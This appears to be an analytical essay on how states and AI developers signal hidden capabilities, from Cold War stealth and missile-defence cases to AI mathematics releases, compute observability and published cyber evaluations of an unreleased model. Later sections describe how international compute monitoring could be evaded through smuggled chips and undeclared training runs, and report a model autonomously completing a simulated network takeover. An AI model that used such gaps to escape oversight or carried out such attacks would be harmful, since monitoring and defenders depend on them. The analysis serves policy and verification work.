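Some capabilities stop working once an adversary understands them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these "clandestine capabilities". For example, if the United States could disable North Korean missiles through a flaw in their electronics, North Korea could repair the flaw as soon as it learned of it, whereas a new tank is still useful after the enemy has seen it. The owner of a clandestine capability has no good way to use it as a deterrent, because an adversary will dismiss a bare claim, and a demonstration might show the adversary how to defend itself.

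Most earlier scholars concluded that states have little incentive to signal such capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a longer article by the same two authors, qualifies this conclusion for long peacetime competitions. James Holmes of the U.S. Naval War College explains the reasoning in *Article Review 145* (2020). A state in a long competition is trying to impress allies, adversaries and its own public, and the political gain from appearing strong may outweigh some loss of advantage in a war that may never come.

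*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) finds that states are more likely to signal a capability when they could duplicate it by other means and when they doubt that the adversary could counter it. A state should hide a capability that it can't replace and that an adversary could easily defeat.

American tracking of Soviet submarines shows what a state can lose if such a secret gets out. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines, but its leaders kept this secret because the Soviets might respond by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring then revealed the secret. The Soviets developed countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover even part of what it had lost.

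The Reagan administration made the opposite choice in 1983, after Soviet air defense forces shot down a Korean airliner. It released intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that Moscow was lying, although this revealed that Americans could listen in. Green and Long suggest that the administration could take this risk because it had other sources of intelligence and the Soviet air defense bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul of its communications.

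A state can sometimes show what a capability does while hiding how it works. Holmes suggests, for example, that a navy could disclose that it can hit ships at a certain range but keep the technical data of the missile and its sensors secret. The United States apparently went further with stealth technology, which makes aircraft hard to detect by radar. It let the Soviets learn that stealth was real but fed them false information about the details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. That is consistent with a successful deception, but Soviet industry may just have been too slow.

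Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in an exchange with Green and Long published as *Correspondence*, discuss the danger that technology will diffuse, which the two variables leave out. An adversary that cannot defeat a capability may still copy it, and so may third countries for which the signal was never intended. Green and Long's framework partly answers this objection, since a state that reveals only what it can replace has something else to fall back on after others copy it. But it would still face better-armed rivals. The choice is difficult when a capability is hard to counter and easy to copy, because the two variables favor revealing it while the risk of diffusion favors keeping it secret.

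Like Green and Long, Mahnken asks how quickly and cheaply a competitor could counter the capability, but he also asks how soon the state that reveals it could take the next step. An AI developer whose next model is nearly ready loses less if rivals copy the current one.

### Stealth aircraft and a suspect missile test

The first American stealth fighter, the F-117, was at different times a latent capability and a secretly deployed one. From 1977, the Air Force flew two small demonstrator aircraft against radars that included real Soviet equipment and found the aircraft almost undetectable. In August 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing a technology that "alters the military balance significantly". The F-117 was not yet operational, so Brown was signaling a latent capability, though one only about two years from deployment. His motives were partly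 domestic, because the Carter administration had cancelled the B-1 bomber and wanted to deflect criticism before an election.

The Air Force declared the F-117 operational in October 1983 but did not acknowledge it until November 1988. During those five years, the Soviets knew about the technology but had no official confirmation that the United States had fielded it. Secrecy limited the aircraft's use as well as its value as a signal. In 1986 the Air Force nearly used it against Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal it.

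The Air Force ranked security above performance, schedule and cost for the B-2 bomber, and secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the price. The Air Force showed the first B-2 to the public in November 1988, eight months before the aircraft flew. Spectators could see that the United States had built a bomber of that shape, but not whether it worked. Operational testing lasted until 1997.

Mahnken reports that after the United States deployed the F-117, the Soviet Union raised spending on air defense by 8 percent a year. He counts such reactions as a benefit, because money spent on radars in Russia could not buy offensive weapons. Diverting a competitor's spending is a different aim from deterrence, and it leads him to recommend some demonstrations that are meant to mislead. A state might show off a technology it knows is a dead end, or hint at one that doesn't exist, so that a competitor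 wastes money responding. Any competitor that has read Mahnken's study therefore has reason to doubt even an honest American demonstration.

In the Homing Overlay Experiment of 1983 and 1984, part of the American missile defense program, the Army tried four times to hit a dummy warhead with an interceptor. The first three attempts failed. The fourth succeeded and seemed to be the first proof that a defense against intercontinental missiles was within reach, but observers still disagreed about the demonstration a decade later.

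The program also included a plan to deceive the Soviet Union. If an interceptor came close to its target, the test directors would blow up the target to simulate a hit. According to Mahnken, they never did so in the first three tests because the interceptors missed by too much, and they removed the explosives before the fourth. But they illuminated the fourth target so that the interceptor's infrared sensors would be more likely to find it. Tim Weiner of The New York Times reported in 1993 that a rigged test had fooled both the Kremlin and Congress. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in 1994 that records indicated the deception program had not affected the 1984 result.

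These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the interceptor may have hit the target even though the Army had made it easier to find. In that case, the test showed that an interceptor could strike a warhead it had located, but not that it could locate an ordinary one. A Soviet analyst who didn't know about the illumination would have drawn too strong a conclusion from a genuine hit.

It isn't clear that the test persuaded anyone in Moscow. Mahnken quotes the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled that Soviet leaders "treated Reagan's statement as a real threat", but that statement, the March 1983 announcement of his missile defense plan, came more than a year before the hit. The Pentagon eventually gave up the deception. The early misses made it hard to present the system as reliable, and if the Soviets had discovered the bluff, they might have doubted American technology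 in general.

### Results that anyone can check

An AI developer can avoid some of these problems by publishing a result that outsiders can check. Finding a mathematical proof may take years, but checking it is usually much easier. If the proof is in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, a computer can check every step. There is no equivalent of the illuminated target, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how favorable the conditions were when the model found it. The developer also doesn't have to give anyone access to the model, and cryptographic methods may let it prove that it has a result without revealing how the result was obtained.

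OpenAI used mathematics in this way several times in 2026. In May it published a disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof came out of the evaluation of an unreleased model, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In a comment that OpenAI published, the mathematician Noga Alon called the disproof "an outstanding achievement". A company will naturally publish favorable comments, but any specialist could examine the argument.

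The ten later results came from an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model. Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* gives the company's estimate that the computation would cost about $2,000, or $200 a problem. Because OpenAI later released a version of Astra to customers, rivals have some reason to expect it to release other models it demonstrates.

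The largest release came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9 percent. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to the Xena Project (November 2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, about 45 percent of the papers, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer could check. That leaves nearly 400 for people to check.

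Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three less than 24 hours after the release. According to a Chinese account, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI revised another 14 at the same time. These are small numbers out of 722, but they reflect only the first day of checking. Because manuscripts can share an error, the number of problems is a better measure of the evidence than the number of papers.

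Checking a proof does not show who found it. A company could secretly hire a team of mathematicians and publish their work as the model's. It might be able to afford this for one problem, but few companies could secretly hire enough specialists to make progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. In the two-type model, an unable developer would have to spend far more to fake the release than to fake one result, so the number of results makes the claim more believable even if none of them is famous.

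Some mathematicians thought the size of the release was intended to impress. A campaign group of professional mathematicians called it a display of power, not of scholarship. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the purpose was to advance human knowledge. It adds that the company is working to release the model responsibly, but gives no release date. A rival could therefore be nearly certain that the model existed and still have little idea of the breakout time.

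Good mathematics is also only indirect evidence of what a model could do against a rival. A cryptographic attack is closer to a hostile use. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a U.S. standard for digital signatures that quantum computers cannot forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000 in usage.

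The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving 128 bits to 64 would cut the work from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>64</sup>. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026). Their decision is strong evidence that the attack works, because they had more reason than anyone to find a mistake in it.

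Nobody had deployed HAWK, so Anthropic could publish the attack without endangering users. Green and Long's variables explain why this was a good choice of demonstration. The attack was a perishable capability that became useless when the designers withdrew HAWK, but the model kept its ability to look for weaknesses in other schemes. An AI developer can often reveal one product of a model without losing the model's capabilities, whereas the United States in the 1960s could not reveal how it tracked one Soviet submarine without endangering its ability to track the rest.

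### Hidden failures

A demonstrator that chooses which results to publish can make an unreliable system look reliable. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A system with a 5 percent success rate will probably fail a single attempt. With 100 hidden attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4 percent.

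| Attempts | Success rate 1% | Success rate 5% | Success rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 89.3% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a rival thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the holder is able. An able holder's system succeeds at a difficult task 80 percent of the time, and an unable holder's 5 percent of the time. If the holder announces a single attempt and succeeds, the rival should raise its belief to 0.87. If the holder may have made 100 attempts in secret before showing a success, the rival's belief should stay at about 0.3, because either type of holder would almost certainly succeed at least once.

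The formula assumes that attempts are independent. A system that always gets stuck at the same step will gain little from trying again, so 100 attempts at one problem may help much less than 100 attempts at different problems. Some tasks are so hard that a weak system has practically no chance, however many attempts it makes. A proof of a famous conjecture is convincing evidence of ability even if the developer hides thousands of failures, but outsiders who don't know about those failures can't tell how often the model could do something similar again.

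How much a low success rate matters depends on how the holder would use the system. A model with a 9 percent success rate solves about one problem in 11. That is not a serious drawback in mathematics, because a failed attempt uses only computing time and a computer can often check which proofs are correct. But a failed cyberattack may alert the defender, and a drone that fails may not get another attempt. A rival that sees one success should therefore worry more about uses in which the holder can fail privately and try again.

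### What a demonstrator has to disclose

The number of attempts is the most important thing to disclose. If OpenAI had published the 722 manuscripts without mentioning the 4,000 problems, readers could not have known whether the model succeeds 9 percent or 90 percent of the time. They would also need to know how the company chose the problems, since a list of neglected problems is easier than a list of famous ones.

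Estimates of the resources needed for a result should include failed attempts. OpenAI estimated that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. If each of the 4,000 problems took that much, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for every problem on which the model made progress. Similarly, Anthropic's figure of $100,000 is for a project that succeeded. To estimate the cost of breaking another scheme, a rival would need to know how many others Anthropic had tried to break.

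Human help is harder to measure. OpenAI disclosed that a person had edited the write-up of one result, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable. Such editing hardly affects the claim that the model did the mathematics. It would matter much more if a person had suggested the key idea or told the model which approaches to abandon.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists use to edit genes. The agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or about 20,000 agent-hours in total. The announcement led to a dispute over how much people had helped. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege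 deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026).

Anthropic responded that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). If so, the company did not get the finding from the Copenhagen team's conversations, but that doesn't show how much guidance the agents had. Other biologists can't tell from the DNA who decided where to look, though they can check whether the enzyme system is in the databases and may work out what it does, which was still unknown in early October.

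A signal of *autonomous* capability depends on whether the agents chose the search strategy themselves or experts had to steer them. Anthropic could run many such searches at once if the agents chose it, but if experts had to steer, the number of experts would limit how many searches it could run. Anthropic could provide evidence by releasing a complete, timestamped record of the instructions people gave the agents and a list of the data the agents could use.

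A more convincing test would let outsiders choose the problems, fix the number of attempts in advance and watch for human intervention. The developer could then neither hide failures nor pick tasks that suited its model. But in September 2026 a group of mathematicians who advise AI companies, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, as well as to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. Constantin quotes the group's fear of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". If companies complied, they could no longer use mathematics to signal what an unreleased model can do. OpenAI replied in effect that it must keep evaluating internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists.

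Even full disclosure of attempts, costs and human help would not show the scale at which the holder could use the capability. If a rival knows that a result takes 32 hours of computing, it still needs to know how many computers the holder has, and what else those computers are used for, to work out how many results the holder could produce in a month.

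## Computing capacity as a signal

The specialized chips that run AI models are among the few parts of a latent capability that outsiders can see. They fill large buildings, draw a lot of power and cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A rival that sees a big cluster of them can infer that the owner has spent heavily and could run many copies of an autonomous system at once, if it has a suitable one.

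The rival can't check that last condition from outside. It also can't tell whether the chips are serving customers, training the next model or sitting in reserve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing capacity. As a first guess, it assigns only half of that share to their frontier AI laboratories, because both companies use much of it for other things, such as Google's cloud business and the software that recommends posts and videos.

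The money spent on chips is weaker evidence of the capability than it seems, because chips cost the same whether or not the buyer has it. A buyer with the capability can earn the money back by selling access to its model, but a buyer without it can also earn the money back by renting the chips to somebody who has a model. A large cluster therefore mostly shows that its owner is rich and that chip makers are willing and allowed to sell to it.

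### Spare capacity as a deterrent

Economists have studied a similar signal in ordinary industries. In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977), Michael Spence argued that an established firm can keep competitors out by building more capacity than it needs. While it has the market to itself, it leaves some of the capacity idle and charges a high price. If a competitor enters, the firm uses all of its capacity, and the price falls so far that the newcomer loses money.

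Avinash Dixit asked in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980) whether an established firm would really flood the market after a competitor entered. Doing so hurts the established firm too, so it will produce only as much as is profitable. Capacity changes how much that is if its cost is sunk, meaning that the firm has already paid and can't get the money back. Each extra unit then costs the firm only the running cost, and a large response may be the most profitable one. If a large response isn't the most profitable, the competitor can ignore the spare capacity.

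Suppose, for illustration, that a developer and a competitor can sell AI services at a price of 100 minus the total units sold by both firms. Each unit of capacity costs 30 to build and 20 to run, and the competitor must also pay 100 to enter. If the developer has built nothing in advance, the two firms sell 16.7 units each, and the competitor earns 278, well over the cost of entry. If the developer already owns 32 units of capacity that have no other use, it runs all of them. The competitor can then earn only 81, so it stays out.

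Data centers do have another use, because their owners can rent them out. A developer that uses its chips to fight a competitor gives up the rent, which works like an additional running cost:

| Rent the developer could get per unit | Developer's sales after entry | Competitor's earnings | Competitor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 81 | Stay out |
| 10 | 30 | 100 | Indifferent |
| 20 | 23.3 | 178 | Enter |
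| 30 | 16.7 | 278 | Enter |

Deterrence fails once the rent exceeds 10, a third of what the capacity cost to build. At a rent of 30, the developer behaves as if it had never built the capacity. A busy rental market makes a data center a safer investment but also weakens it as a threat, because the developer can rent out the capacity instead of using it.

Dixit also found that, in his basic model, a firm would not build capacity that sat idle before a competitor entered. The developer in the example would sell from all 32 units even without a competitor, so idle chips are not necessarily more threatening than busy ones.

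In practice, firms seldom seem to use spare capacity in this way. Marvin Lieberman examined 38 chemical products in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (1987) and found that incumbents rarely held excess capacity to deter entry. Most of it existed because demand fluctuated and plants come in large units. AI developers have the same reasons to own spare chips, so rivals should not assume that these are a warning. The market is also growing quickly enough to absorb a reserve. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months.

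The theory fits companies better than governments. Lost rent will hardly deter a government that fears an attack, but the government needs to get the chips back in time. If its contracts let it remove customers within a day, renting out a reserve adds only a day to the breakout time, and the customers pay for the reserve in the meantime.

### From chips to agents

A rival that knows the size of a cluster can estimate how many agents the cluster could run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, do this for the whole world. They multiply the number of chips that manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027 by the number of agents each chip can run simultaneously. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding tools. For a single cluster, it makes sense to add the share of chips that the owner can free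 from other work:

agents at once = chips × share available × agents per chip.

The example below rests on these assumptions:

- The cluster has 100,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300.
- The owner can free half of them.
- Each chip can run 2 agents with a top-tier model or 40 with a cheaper one.

The cluster could then run 100,000 top-tier agents. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee, so these agents would work as many hours as 420,000 full-time employees. The assumed 20-fold difference between the models is consistent with Li and Bye's totals, which imply that the same hardware could run 11 to 57 times as many agents with the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro as with the best models.

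| Share of chips available | Top-tier agents | Cheaper agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 2 million |
| 100% | 200,000 | 4 million |

Even a rival that knows the exact number of chips can only narrow the number of agents they could run to between 20,000 and 4 million, a 200-fold range. The number of agents per chip also changes over time. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew faster than its raw computing speed, which grew only 2.6-fold. This is partly because running agents also depends on memory and on communication between chips. An analyst who extrapolated from speed alone would have underestimated the growth in capacity by nearly half.

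Doubling the number of agents doesn't necessarily double what they accomplish. At the 32 hours per problem estimated earlier for OpenAI's mathematics release, 100,000 agents could make progress on 2.25 million problems in a 30-day month, but nobody has a list of 2.25 million open problems that suit the model. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large groups of agents working in parallel bring dramatic gains in capability. The number of agents is most informative for work that can be divided into many independent pieces, such as searching thousands of networks for known weaknesses.

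### How quickly a hardware lead shrinks

The same work soon needs much less hardware. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for instance, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

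If the hardware required falls as fast as the price, a rival a year from now would need about 7,700 chips, one-thirteenth as many, to match the current performance of the cluster of 100,000. This probably overstates the fall in the number of chips, because prices also drop when chips improve and when sellers accept smaller profits. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition drives the price down. The factor of 13 is therefore a better estimate of how much a rival's required budget falls than of how many fewer chips it needs.

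The rate also depends on the task and on how it is measured. Roodman and Bye found a fall of 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates for two mathematics tests that differ even more, at 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found from 21,024 posted prices that the price of AI services of constant quality only roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models that reason at length produce much more text for each task.

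| Measure | Annual fall in price | Holding that matches 100,000 chips after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, newly reached performance | 75-fold | 1,300 |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 7,700 |
| Roodman and Bye, two years later | 4.7-fold | 21,000 |
| Zhu, constant quality | 2.1-fold | 48,000 |
| Zhu, completed task | None | 100,000 |

Roodman and Bye's average is the better guide for a rival that only wants to match last year's performance, because that rival can choose the cheapest model that does so. But their benchmarks measure mathematics, science questions and games, whereas autonomous systems do long, open-ended work. Zhu's result per task is a useful warning for that kind of work. The true figure for agents is probably between the two.

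The holder can keep its advantage as AI gets cheaper, because its own 100,000 chips also do more each year. It may still be able to run 13 times as many agents as a rival with 7,700 chips. But it loses any advantage that depends on a fixed level of performance. If an attack takes 100,000 chips today, many more states and companies will be able to carry it out next year. A demonstration that relies on computing power alone also becomes easier to fake. In the two-type model, a fake that costs an unable holder 14 this year would cost about 1 next year, far less than the benefit of 10.

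### Training compute and what it reveals

Outsiders have also tried to infer how capable a model is from the computing power used to train it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave two reasons for caution in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that better algorithms, rather than more hardware, have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Anthropic used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

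Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, about 32,000 chips can complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A training run for a very strong model could thus use 1.6 percent of one supplier's output for one quarter.

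At least one outside analyst has already lowered an estimate of how much computing Anthropic uses for training. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models on about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing, but halved that guess in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong. Nesov also pointed out that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's models, so the strongest ones may have needed more.

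This affects what a rival can conclude from not seeing hardware more than what it can conclude from seeing it. Suppose again that a rival thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a holder is able. If 95 percent of able holders and 50 percent of unable ones own a large cluster, seeing one raises the rival's belief only to 0.45, while seeing none lowers it to 0.04. Now suppose that better methods let more developers manage without a large cluster, so that only 70 percent of able holders own one. Seeing none then lowers the rival's belief to 0.20 instead of 0.04, so failing to find a large cluster is much less reassuring.

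A developer still needs compute for experiments and failed runs as well as for the final training run, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some improved methods also work best at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by only 10 percent in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. A rival that stole or copied such a method would gain little from it without a large cluster.

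The same article by Kaplan shows that a company's models can become much more capable without any visible change in hardware. Its charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored significantly higher than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Outsiders learned this from a chart Anthropic published and could not have learned it from photographs of the company's data centers.

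### What outsiders can observe

Buildings and power connections are the easiest things to find. If a site draws 200 megawatts and each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the site has room for about 100,000 chips. If the power per chip is off by 25 percent in either direction, the estimate ranges from 80,000 to 133,000 chips. That uncertainty is small compared with the 200-fold range in the number of agents. Capacity estimates also allow comparisons between sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center.

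Sales and trade records show roughly where chips go. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. But these records miss chips that buyers obtain illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, as many as in the example cluster.

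Company accounts help show how much a developer spends. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But the total doesn't show outsiders how much went to serving customers and how much to building new models. Outsiders can learn even less about a government program with a secret budget.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that these gaps are dangerous. It criticizes a proposal that states threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking AI dominance, which requires each state to know how far the others have progressed. The United States might miss a new model architecture, or it might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that China is racing ahead when it is preparing a national cloud service. The article's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose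 R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025 because DeepSeek had developed it with much less infrastructure than leading American models required.

Three other things make observation harder. A breakthrough may come too quickly for intelligence services to notice in time. The work may be spread over many laboratories and sites. And spying closely enough to follow the work could help the spying country catch up, so the target has a reason to keep everyone out.

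A holder that wants its rivals to know about its capability, unlike a state hiding one, can make the observer's job easier, but it cannot control which conclusion the observer draws. A government that builds a cluster for hospitals and universities may alarm its neighbors without meaning to. Conversely, a small developer with an unusually efficient method looks weak because it has few chips, so it would do better to demonstrate what its system can do.

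### Declaring and verifying compute

Developers could disclose what they use their chips for. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how a company divides its computing power, along with measures of AI's role in research and of human oversight. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that from July 13 to 20, safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute and AI-driven research used about 12 percent.

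Such figures address the question that satellite images can't settle. If half of the 100,000 chips in the example did research and development, 12 percent of that half would be 6,000 chips. But a rival needs the total to make this calculation, and a percentage for one week doesn't show how quickly the company could move its other chips to the same work. The figures would also be cheap talk without the outside evaluators.

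Inspectors could check some declarations without learning the holder's secrets. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* recommends "structured transparency", in which rivals agree on ways to confirm particular facts while keeping sensitive details hidden. Yonadav Shavit worked out a version for training in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the owner would give inspectors a record of each training run. The inspectors would then check that the snapshots from a sample of chips matched the record.

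A fairly small sample of chips can be enough to detect an undeclared run. If an owner uses 1 percent of its chips for such a run, a check of 300 randomly chosen chips has a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 95 percent, chance of including at least one of them. This works only for chips that the inspectors know about. The smuggled chips in the earlier estimate would not be on any inspector's list, and if they were comparable to H100s, they would be enough for three simultaneous training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations each.

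Kaplan's figures make this gap more serious. backslashN, who wrote the LessWrong post, called them really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because unmonitored ones may soon be big enough to be dangerous. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. If a very strong model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and new methods made training three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10<sup>26</sup> to reproduce it. Monitoring would then remain useful, but the size threshold for monitoring clusters would have to keep falling as methods improve.

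A holder that wants to signal could use verification to support a more specific claim than a building alone can support. It could register a reserve cluster and let inspectors confirm that the cluster is idle or rented out on contracts the holder can interrupt. The inspectors could also time how long it takes to load a model and start the agents. The rival would then know the scale of a possible deployment and part of the breakout time, but someone would still have to test the model to find out what each agent could do.

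## Published assessments of capability

A developer can show outsiders what a model can do without giving them the model by testing it, or having an outside body test it, and publishing the scores. If models already on sale have taken the same tests, a rival can compare the unreleased model with them. Such assessments usually count failures as well as successes, so a rival can learn more from them than from a demonstration, but it has to trust whoever ran the tests.

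### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attack on HAWK, and said it would not release the model generally. It described the model's abilities and risks in its *System Card* (2026). According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the card is 244 pages long and was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not making commercially available.

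Anthropic said it wanted defenders to have Mythos Preview first because of the model's skill at hacking. Without human help, the model could find flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers did not know about, and write programs to exploit them. This skill could help defenders repair software or help attackers break into it.

Anthropic gave selected partners access to the model through a program described in its *Project Glasswing*. The eleven outside launch partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and set prices of $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, so Anthropic had deployed it for defensive work but had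 not deployed it for attacks or released it to the wider market.

Anthropic held the model back voluntarily. It stated in the card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to do so. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that some critics called the restrictions overblown or a public relations move. Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations thought Project Glasswing was a responsible step, but in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security* he also called it an "elite and limited commercial consortium" and pointed out that it left out Anthropic's rival OpenAI. The software developer Simon Willison accepted Anthropic's explanation, writing that the security risks "really are credible" and that giving trusted teams extra time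 was a reasonable trade-off.

A company that wants publicity may still be telling the truth, so its motives don't settle whether its model was as good as it claimed. The decision to withhold the model doesn't settle this either. In the two-type model, an able company loses sales by withholding, while a bluffing company loses nothing because it has no such model to sell.

Project Glasswing was better evidence because dozens of organizations could try the model themselves. Google, which develops competing models, would have had good reason to complain if Mythos Preview had been ordinary.

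The announcement gave less information about breakout time. Anthropic wrote in April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally and first needed better safeguards against misuse. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* added that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no developer yet had strong enough safeguards. But on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the release came with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure.

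A competitor that expected the missing safeguards to take a year would have overestimated the delay. A state worried about an attack should have assumed an even shorter breakout time, because a holder that wanted to use the model against a rival would not have had to wait for safeguards, which keep customers from misusing a model. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the public heard of the model.

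### The AI Security Institute's tests

The most detailed outside evidence came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

One of the two kinds of test AISI used was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

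Such challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack links many steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished the attack.

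Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure did not show whether it could attack industrial equipment.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10, as many as the earlier Mythos Preview.

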